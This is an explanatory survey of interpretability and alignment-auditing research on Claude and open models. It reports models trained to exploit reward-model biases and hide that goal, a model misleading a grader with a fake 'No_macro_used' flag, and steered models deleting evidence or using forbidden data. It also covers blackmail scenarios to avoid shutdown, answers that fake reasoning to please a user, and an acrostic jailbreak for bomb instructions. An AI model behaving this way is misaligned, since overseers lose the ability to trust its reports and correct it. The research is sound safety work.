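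When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph contained no such procedure. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process, so the two need not match.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is a demanding test because the graph implied a specific wrong digit, and Haiku produced it. The researchers did not find out how Haiku determines that a citation requires addition.

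### One concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were similar. Language-independent features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

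If Haiku handles the operation, the word and the language separately, researchers should be able to change one without disturbing the others. They tried all three:

- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made Haiku give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The synonym features came from an English prompt but worked in French and Chinese too.
- Replacing smallness with heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
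- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

The synonym features needed about four times their usual activation before the answer changed.

To see how common such sharing is, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects and compared the features active on each with those active on its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. English still seemed to be the default, since the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

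### Familiar names and invented answers

Language models sometimes make up facts, partly because their early training rewards a plausible guess. Later training teaches them to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism by asking Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is invented or at least obscure, and Haiku declined to answer.

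A group of "can't answer" features led Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar people. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate this group, so declining seems to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When Haiku was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppressed both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

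Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question should therefore make Haiku invent an answer. Setting them to five times their reference activation cut the probability that Haiku would start to decline from 99.7% to 9%, and "Chess" became its most likely answer. In one test, however, activating the features for unfamiliar names failed to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, even at 20 times their reference activation, so the graph had captured only part of the mechanism.

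The same circuit helps explain a mistake that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, Haiku declined to name a paper. Haiku may therefore have answered because it recognized Karpathy's name, which is possible without remembering what he wrote.

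### Refusals and a way around them

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. In the graph, features for this danger activated features for harmful requests, which led to the refusal. When the researchers removed the danger features, Haiku wrote the advertisement. When they removed only the features for harmful requests, it wrote a public safety warning. Haiku's knowledge of a danger is therefore at least partly separate from its decision to refuse.

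Features for particular harms, such as blackmail, are mostly active in ordinary text. Across prompts, they feed into general features for harmful requests, which are mostly active in conversations. The researchers suggest that Haiku first learned about many kinds of harm from text, and that later training connected them to refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also examines a prompt that partly defeated Haiku's refusal mechanism. The prompt asked Haiku to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to comply, then stopped at the start of the next sentence. The attribution graph showed that Haiku had produced each letter separately and had not represented the whole word until after writing it. Even then, Haiku did not connect the word with the request to make something.

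To test this, the researchers activated a feature for making bombs just after Haiku wrote the word "bomb", and Haiku refused at once. When they activated features for bombs in general, refusal never became the most likely response, however strong the activation. Because the graph had also linked the eventual refusal to features for new sentences, the researchers asked Haiku to leave out punctuation, which made the trick somewhat more effective.

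### Written reasoning and actual computation

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people may want to use this text to check the models. Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems in which Haiku wrote an 8 at the same point for different reasons.

In the first problem, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed features for taking the square root of 64, which matched the steps Haiku wrote.

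The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot calculate directly. In one of them, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The researchers saw no calculation in the graph and concluded that Haiku was probably guessing, but the dictionary could have missed a calculation.

In the remaining problem, the user asked for five times the cosine, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The correct answer is 3, since the cosine is about 0.755. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The attribution graph showed that Haiku had worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get the 0.8 it presented as a calculated value.

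Suppressing the features for the user's 4, or for dividing by 5, moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's claim to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku's reasoning ended at that number each time. In the square root problem, Haiku gave the correct answer whatever the user claimed.

Of these cases, this one is closest to a safety check, because the written reasoning looked honest and the graph showed that it wasn't. But the researchers had designed the problem and already suspected what they would find. The graph also didn't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer.

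### Where the method failed

These examples come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues list several situations in which it gives little insight:

- The prompt is longer than about 100 tokens, the most they had managed.
- The reasoning is spread over sentences or paragraphs, while a graph explains only one output token.
- The model takes many internal steps.
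- The prompt contains obscure names or disguised language, so error nodes dominate the graph.
- The model copies an earlier word, as in the text about Aunt Sally.
- The question is why a model did *not* do something.

Graphs normally include only active features. This limitation is important for safety because an invented answer can depend on "can't answer" features that something else has switched off. The researchers found the circuit for unfamiliar names by comparing prompts about Batkin and Jordan. Without such a pair, they would have had to guess which of millions of inactive features mattered.

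Reading the graphs is also slow. A trained researcher could sometimes spot the main mechanism in ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually took an hour or two, and testing could take longer. In its summary of the work, Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, while the written reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words.

### Outside users and tests

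In May 2025, Anthropic released its open-source tools for making these graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), people can create, label and share graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, and test their explanations by changing feature values. Anthropic had already used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and features shared across languages in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are much smaller than commercial models.

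That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations jointly published replications and extensions, with Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath among the authors. Neuronpedia announced in its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, cross-layer transcoders for the same two models and a training library from EleutherAI for groups with little computing power. By 2026, Neuronpedia also offered graphs from OpenMOSS that trace attention.

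Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the joint work, tested the method on a mechanism in GPT-2 that Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had analyzed in 2023 without transcoders. GPT-2 can complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 with a later year, so it must somehow compare two numbers. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but may divide up a mechanism differently than other methods do.

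That supports using graphs to find mechanisms but leaves some doubt about whether the parts they show are ones the model itself uses. It is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that the graphs predict broad effects better than exact ones. But comparing years in GPT-2 is one simple task in a small model, so it is weak evidence about graphs of long or unusual prompts.

### Explaining where a model attends

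In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the largest gap in the graphs. A head's attention score compares a query with a key, so if each of the two activation vectors is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (W_Q u_m) · (W_K v_n) + remaining terms

Here a_m and u_m are the activation and direction of a feature at token i, and b_n and v_n are those of a feature at token j. The remaining terms cover biases and whatever the dictionary doesn't capture. Researchers can sort the feature pairs by size to see which ones made the head attend to a token.

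Researchers also need to know which heads carried the information along each edge. In the original graphs, an edge could pass through heads in many layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With five layers of 20 heads each, there are about four million routes, because a route can also bypass any layer. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, their method loses the fixed connections through MLP layers that transcoders provide.

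The new graphs explained several cases that the old ones had not. After "Aunt Sally" and a second "Aunt", the important heads attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the earlier "Sally", for these heads only, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the heads attended to the correct-answer features the team already knew of. The researchers could not fully trace how Haiku recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid part of the path.

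Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads responded when the color and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to recall the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

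The method explains a head's attention scores better than it explains which tokens the head attends to. Attention to one token depends on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to a token because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues could inspect those lower scores by hand but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

### Counting along a curve

Text often has a fixed line width, and a model that continues it has to predict where each line will break. Its input is tokens of different lengths, so it has to track how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku does this.

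Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the character count as a position along a curve in activation space. The curve is a simple manifold. Many dictionary features lie along it, each active over a limited range of counts. They compare these features to place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

Attention heads then "twist" these curves, which helps Haiku compute how much room is left on the line. To see why, suppose the current count and the line width are unit vectors on a circle, at angles θ and φ. Their dot product is cos(θ − φ), which is largest when the line is full. If a head first rotates the count by a fixed angle δ, the product becomes cos(θ − φ + δ), which is largest when the count is a fixed distance short of the width. The head can then signal that the end of the line is near. Haiku's curves are more complicated than a circle,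 but the principle is similar.

This is an example of the problem Olah raised in 2024 about features that lie on circles. A list of every feature along the curve would not show that together they represent a single number.

It is not yet clear how common such curves are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models on four other tasks: tracking bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity from nearby tokens. When it had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This is a little surprising, since counting the characters in a line also requires adding up the lengths of many tokens.

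Attempts to reproduce the original result gave mixed support. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and disagreed with Anthropic's account. The curve in Haiku may therefore be one of several ways models keep count.

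### Similar labels, different effects

How accurately a graph describes a model depends on the labels of its features, which researchers usually base on the texts that activate each feature most. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner, also at Anthropic, showed that such labels can be misleading. When they asked a model for the color of grass, two active features both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

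The two features differed in which later features they connected to. The one that mattered led to features for naming colors, while the other led to features for web color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information, and the researchers scored it by where it placed the right one, from 0 for first to 1 for last:

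| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it favors | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the usual labels were barely better than chance. But the researchers had chosen groups that were hard to tell apart, which makes the labels look worse than they are in general. They also used only ten groups and presented the work as preliminary.

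The same problem arises in safety work. When tested in a scenario where an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Searching a list of features for "desperation" would have found all of them, but their labels would not have shown which one to watch.

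### Explanations of chosen cases

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs. The couplet shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, not that it always does. The examples are also a biased sample, because the researchers could report only mechanisms their tools could reveal.

Within those limits, the graphs led to discoveries the researchers probably would not have made by testing their own guesses. They had expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them, and its method of addition also surprised them.

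Finding no dangerous mechanism is much less informative than finding one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and a 25% chance that the graphs would reveal it if it were there. If the graphs reveal nothing, the chance that the model contains one falls only to about 8%. With a 95% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method would quite likely miss an important mechanism, and that finding nothing should change an assessment of a model's safety only modestly.

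## Audits for hidden goals, 2025

An alignment audit is a systematic search for unwanted goals or behavior in a model. Nobody can measure how often an audit would miss a hidden goal in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows for certain what goals such a model has. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a model with a goal they had chosen and asked colleagues to find it, a test described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

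### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would be likely to approve of them. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit the mistakes instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues built such a model in three steps:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, supposedly discovered in an Oxford study. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.
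2. They trained it to give answers that exploit most of these biases, but held back five as a test.
3. They trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

One of the five test biases was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Training never rewarded these verses, but the model wrote more of them as it learned to exploit the other biases. It also became more likely to exploit new biases that the researchers described in a prompt. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models, not just a set of habits.

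Another supposed bias in the documents was that reward models gave extremely low scores to answers that admitted the influence of flaws in training. This gave the model a reason to hide its objective, since hiding it was also a way of pursuing it. Evan Hubinger told VentureBeat that building the model was "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

### The auditing game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it.

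The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks on the model and searches of the training data. It is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed, because those teams also had the training data. The invented documents described the biases in plain words, so anyone who searched for the right term could read about them. Auditors could use features to choose search terms, for example by looking at those active on the token that introduces the assistant's answer. But Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder partly on the same documents, which made it more likely to have a feature for the biases. Auditors of a real model would be unlikely to find its goal written down in the training text.

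Questioning could also work if it was indirect. The model had learned to keep its secret when answering as an assistant, so Marks and colleagues tried putting it in other roles:

- When they made it write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases.
- When they had it continue a text about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did.

At the second rate, 25 samples give about a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer.

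This weakness may have been specific to that one model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. Both methods worked at first, but they revealed almost nothing after the model had learned to resist questioning.

The replication also tested an autoencoder that another group had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. The researchers ranked its features by total activation on the assistant token and examined the top 20. One was active on the documents about the Oxford study and where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. In the ordinary model, the same feature was polysemantic and responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers recognized its new role because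 they already knew the biases. They did not run a game, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

### The planted goal in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs of Anthropic's original model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. They trained the transcoder on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on conversations. One feature represented the biases from the Oxford study, and in ordinary text it was active almost only in passages that mentioned the study or its biases.

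The researchers wrote 100 short questions and statements and tested the feature on each one, both as a user's message to an assistant and as plain text. The feature was active on all 100 messages but on only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem. The model had apparently made the biases part of the assistant's character, so that they were available whatever the user asked about.

In the graphs, features for conversations and AI activated this feature and five related ones. These combined with features for the subject, such as poetry or law, to produce the biased behavior. Suppressing the bias features made the behavior much less common:

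| Behavior | Normal rate | Rate with bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote, after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The first two are test biases, so the graphs show how the model carried its strategy over to behavior it had never practiced.

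By contrast, the path through the bias features was weak when the model answered "Chocolate" to a question about the best ingredient to put in a soup. Stronger paths ran directly to the answer from general cooking features, such as one for herbs. Training had rewarded chocolate directly, and the model had evidently acquired a habit of recommending it as well as a goal. Strongly suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". But a model with only the habit would recommend chocolate without representing any reason for it. Lewis Smith raised this kind of case against the proposal to list features.

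Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal, the biases and the documents before they started, so they were using graphs to explain a known goal, which does not test whether graphs can reveal an unknown one. The main feature would have been easy to label from its examples. The strongest examples for the other five were harder to interpret, and someone who did not know about the biases could have overlooked them.

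### Audits of more models

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because anyone who has played once knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or flattering the user. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

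The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary questioning alone. The best tool raised the success rate to 58% by having a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model.

Autoencoders helped in some cases. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs by questioning alone. With the autoencoder, whose features pointed it toward AI policy, it succeeded in eight. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output format of programming problems, which was a clue, but the agent kept asking general questions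 about coding and missed the behavior. People or a stronger agent might have made better use of the same evidence.

How a model had learned its behavior mattered at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behavior and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the results worse. The model in the 2025 game had also learned partly from documents, so its auditors may have had a relatively easy target.

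*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that have planted biases in medical questions. An auditing agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily the models stated their bias. The pattern was similar when the agent could use tools such as sparse autoencoders. If that holds generally, tools for reading a model's internals work best on models that readily state their biases, where the tools are least needed.

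### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release

In September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model. As far as the company knew, nobody had done this before with a leading model. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes the results. Nobody had planted a goal this time, so the researchers began by looking for what had changed during training.

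The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model from late in its training. They then compared each feature's average activation in an early version and in the final one, on several sets of test prompts. Some were honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. On two of the four misalignment tests, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were also among the ten that increased most on at least one test.

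The model seemed to have become more responsive to signs that a situation was artificial. On the main set of honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase. The top-ten lists also included features for C# code and for colons in structured data, so people had to decide which changes mattered. Anthropic already had a reason to care about the increased response to artificial situations, because the model had increasingly been stating in its answers that it was being tested.

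The researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, to find out whether this recognition affected the model's behavior. Ten were dictionary features, and the other four were differences between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

In one honeypot, Claude is a company's AI assistant and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. It learns from its emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the evidence during maintenance without leaving a record. Claude normally refused to do so. When researchers suppressed a direction for "testing", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognizing a test can influence Claude even when it doesn't say so.

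The results varied between tests:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Claude mention tests less often, but the rate of misaligned actions rose to no more than 5% for most of them and did not rise at all for some. Suppressing ten random features by the same amount, as a control, produced no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts without steering.

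The researchers also suppressed some of the directions during longer automated conversations. When they suppressed the feature for fake content, Claude trained a content filter on private user data marked "do not use" and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another conversation, it kept a mine at full production after a local clinic reported 47 cases of poisoning from the water.

Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests accounts for only some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or situations, and did not pursue goals of its own. The researchers suspected that recognizing a test simply reminds Claude of its ethical principles. They found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but noted that this did not conclusively rule out strategic deception.

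### How far the steering result can be trusted

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* provides some direct evidence that this kind of steering can work. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during tests but not in real use. Steering then made it act during tests as it did in real use. The researchers knew how the model should act if the steering worked, which nobody knows for Claude.

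Steering can also change behavior for reasons unrelated to recognizing tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its steering directions might combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, and that strong steering might have weakened Claude's reasoning. In the honeypot about the students, Claude deleted the files without discussing whether it should, though it usually does discuss this when it misbehaves without steering.

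The control with random features answers part of this objection by showing that suppressing arbitrary features of the same size was not enough. But the four directions from contrasting prompts, including the one used in that honeypot, had different sizes and no matching controls. According to gentic.news, a later replication of Anthropic's steering method tested many control directions made from contrasting texts, and some of these, though unrelated to testing, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the intended directions did. The replication used a different model, but its finding makes the result for Sonnet 4.5 less convincing, especially for the four directions from contrasting prompts.

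The sample is also small. Eight misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so it is unclear from the honeypots whether the steered Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4, which had a rate of 11%. The difference on research sabotage is much larger and more convincing.

The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They took ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned a test. The activations of the four features predicted which of the remaining answers were misaligned, but only weakly, though better than chance. Recognition of tests, as these features measure it, therefore explains only a small part of why the model misbehaved in some cases and not others.

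Steering may instead have done too little. Claude still mentioned tests in some conditions, and it may have recognized other tests without relying on the directions that were steered. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Alexa Pan argued on the Alignment Forum that recognizing tests seemed to make Sonnet 4.5 look better behaved than it was.

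Anthropic repeated the method on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Suppression again made the model mention tests less often, but it had little effect on misaligned behavior. Hua suggests in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that training explains the difference. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the honeypots it later used as tests. It stopped doing this for Opus 4.5, so that model may have relied less on recognizing a test as a cue to behave well. Hua also points out that Anthropic steered only the middle layer, and would have trusted the result more if the model had stopped mentioning tests altogether. A commenter objects that this could be misleading too, since steering might stop a model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognizing them.

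A discussion of *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* includes an argument for Claude's alignment that does not rely on steering. Claude also behaved well in the tests that gave it too little context to distinguish them from real use. A commenter answered that a model with a secret goal would usually do best to misbehave very rarely, so good behavior in such tests is weak evidence against deceptive alignment.

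### Finding a goal and ruling one out

Auditors need only one sound line of evidence to show that a model has a hidden goal. That evidence might start from a document in the training data, a strange answer, or a feature whose suppression changes the model's behavior. Ruling out a hidden goal would require an exhaustive audit, as would a safety guarantee.

These audits also began with some information about what to look for. The teams in the game could expect to find something, and Lindsey and colleagues knew exactly what they were looking for. The auditing agent in *How to train your model organism* started with ten answers that showed the bias. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated a change it had already noticed in the model's answers. Its comparison of two versions could not have revealed a goal that was already present in the early version and stayed equally active, or one that none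 of the test prompts triggered.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* asks how an audit could rule out problems it did not find, and presents auditing games as a way to approach the question. If auditors find most planted goals, a clean result on another model should be stronger evidence that it has no hidden goal. Repeating an audit could also help. If each of five audits has a 50% chance of finding a goal and their failures are unrelated, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. But audits that use similar tools tend to fail on the same models, as the results for the hardest group in *AuditBench* suggest, so five audits of a model in that group might be little better than one.

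A success rate from games also applies only to the kinds of goals that researchers know how to plant. Anthropic has since run a blind game with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, which make it possible to count false alarms. The three saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that auditors could catch a model that hides its goal. A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model than one added in a short final stage, and nobody has a collection of models with such accidental goals to practice on.

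The proposal to list every feature was meant to avoid this dependence on examples, since any goal would have to use some feature on the list. The 2025 audits used partial dictionaries, and in the game the teams could have reached the same answer from the training data. The audits are good evidence that an incomplete dictionary can help an investigation, but no evidence that anyone can complete one, since a dictionary that lacked most of the model's features could have led to the same discovery.

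## Text readouts and the change of priorities, 2026

An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder has to work out what the active dictionary features mean. In 2026 Anthropic's team published two tools that translate activations directly into words. A natural language autoencoder describes one activation vector in a few short paragraphs. The Jacobian lens lists the words that the vector tends to make the model output. Both tools came out of a change in priorities that the team announced in December, when it said it had moved away from trying to understand models completely.

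### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives one activation vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
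- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.

Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

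The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to bring its output closer to h. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error cannot be backpropagated through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, it generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the best reconstructions more likely. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains that the second model is needed because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. A description therefore can't be graded directly, but it can be graded by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it.

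This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. Some early runs, started without suitable preparation, produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

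### Clues in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, a user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned any other.

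The model seemed fixated on what the user's native language "really" was. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. This is the most convincing of the cases because the researchers formed their guess from the descriptions and then confirmed it in the training data.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with "ends in 91" features active while the model was still reading the problem.

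The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That seems plausible, although it would be wrong if the tool had missed an earlier plan.

In a training transcript from a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions prohibited macros (short commands that expand into longer code). The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Its output did not explain why. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

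### Tests of whether the descriptions are true

These descriptions often contain errors, and their fluency makes the errors easy to believe. When the researchers repeated the carrot-and-rabbit rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit", but they also quoted a line of verse that was not in the prompt.

To measure such errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims about the input text and judge each one. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a source that the text did not mention. False claims were common, and their frequency did not change during training. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, so the researchers look for repeated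 themes and give little weight to single details.

They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. If the verbalizer hid information in its choice of words or the order of its points, rewording or reordering a description should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, at least for the amount of training these models had. The researchers thought much more training would probably produce one.

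Both tests concern the input text. Audits depend on claims about what the model is computing, and there are no known answers to check those against. The researchers therefore edited descriptions and observed the effect on the model. In the rhyming example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes to related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then used the difference between the two vectors to steer Opus 4.6. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" about half the time.

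That result might show only that the vector promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment ruled out this kind of explanation in a different case. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit did not favor any particular number, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

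The largest test checked whether Opus 4.6 recognizes that it is being tested. In one transcript of a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario". To see how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of many transcripts and counted the model as aware in a transcript if any of the 50 tokens' descriptions mentioned an evaluation. An automated grader made these judgments, which matched those of two of the authors on 97% of a sample.

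By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was two in 50, or 4%, and both sessions were about designing evaluations. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score just above 5% on an evaluation doesn't by itself show more awareness than in ordinary sessions.

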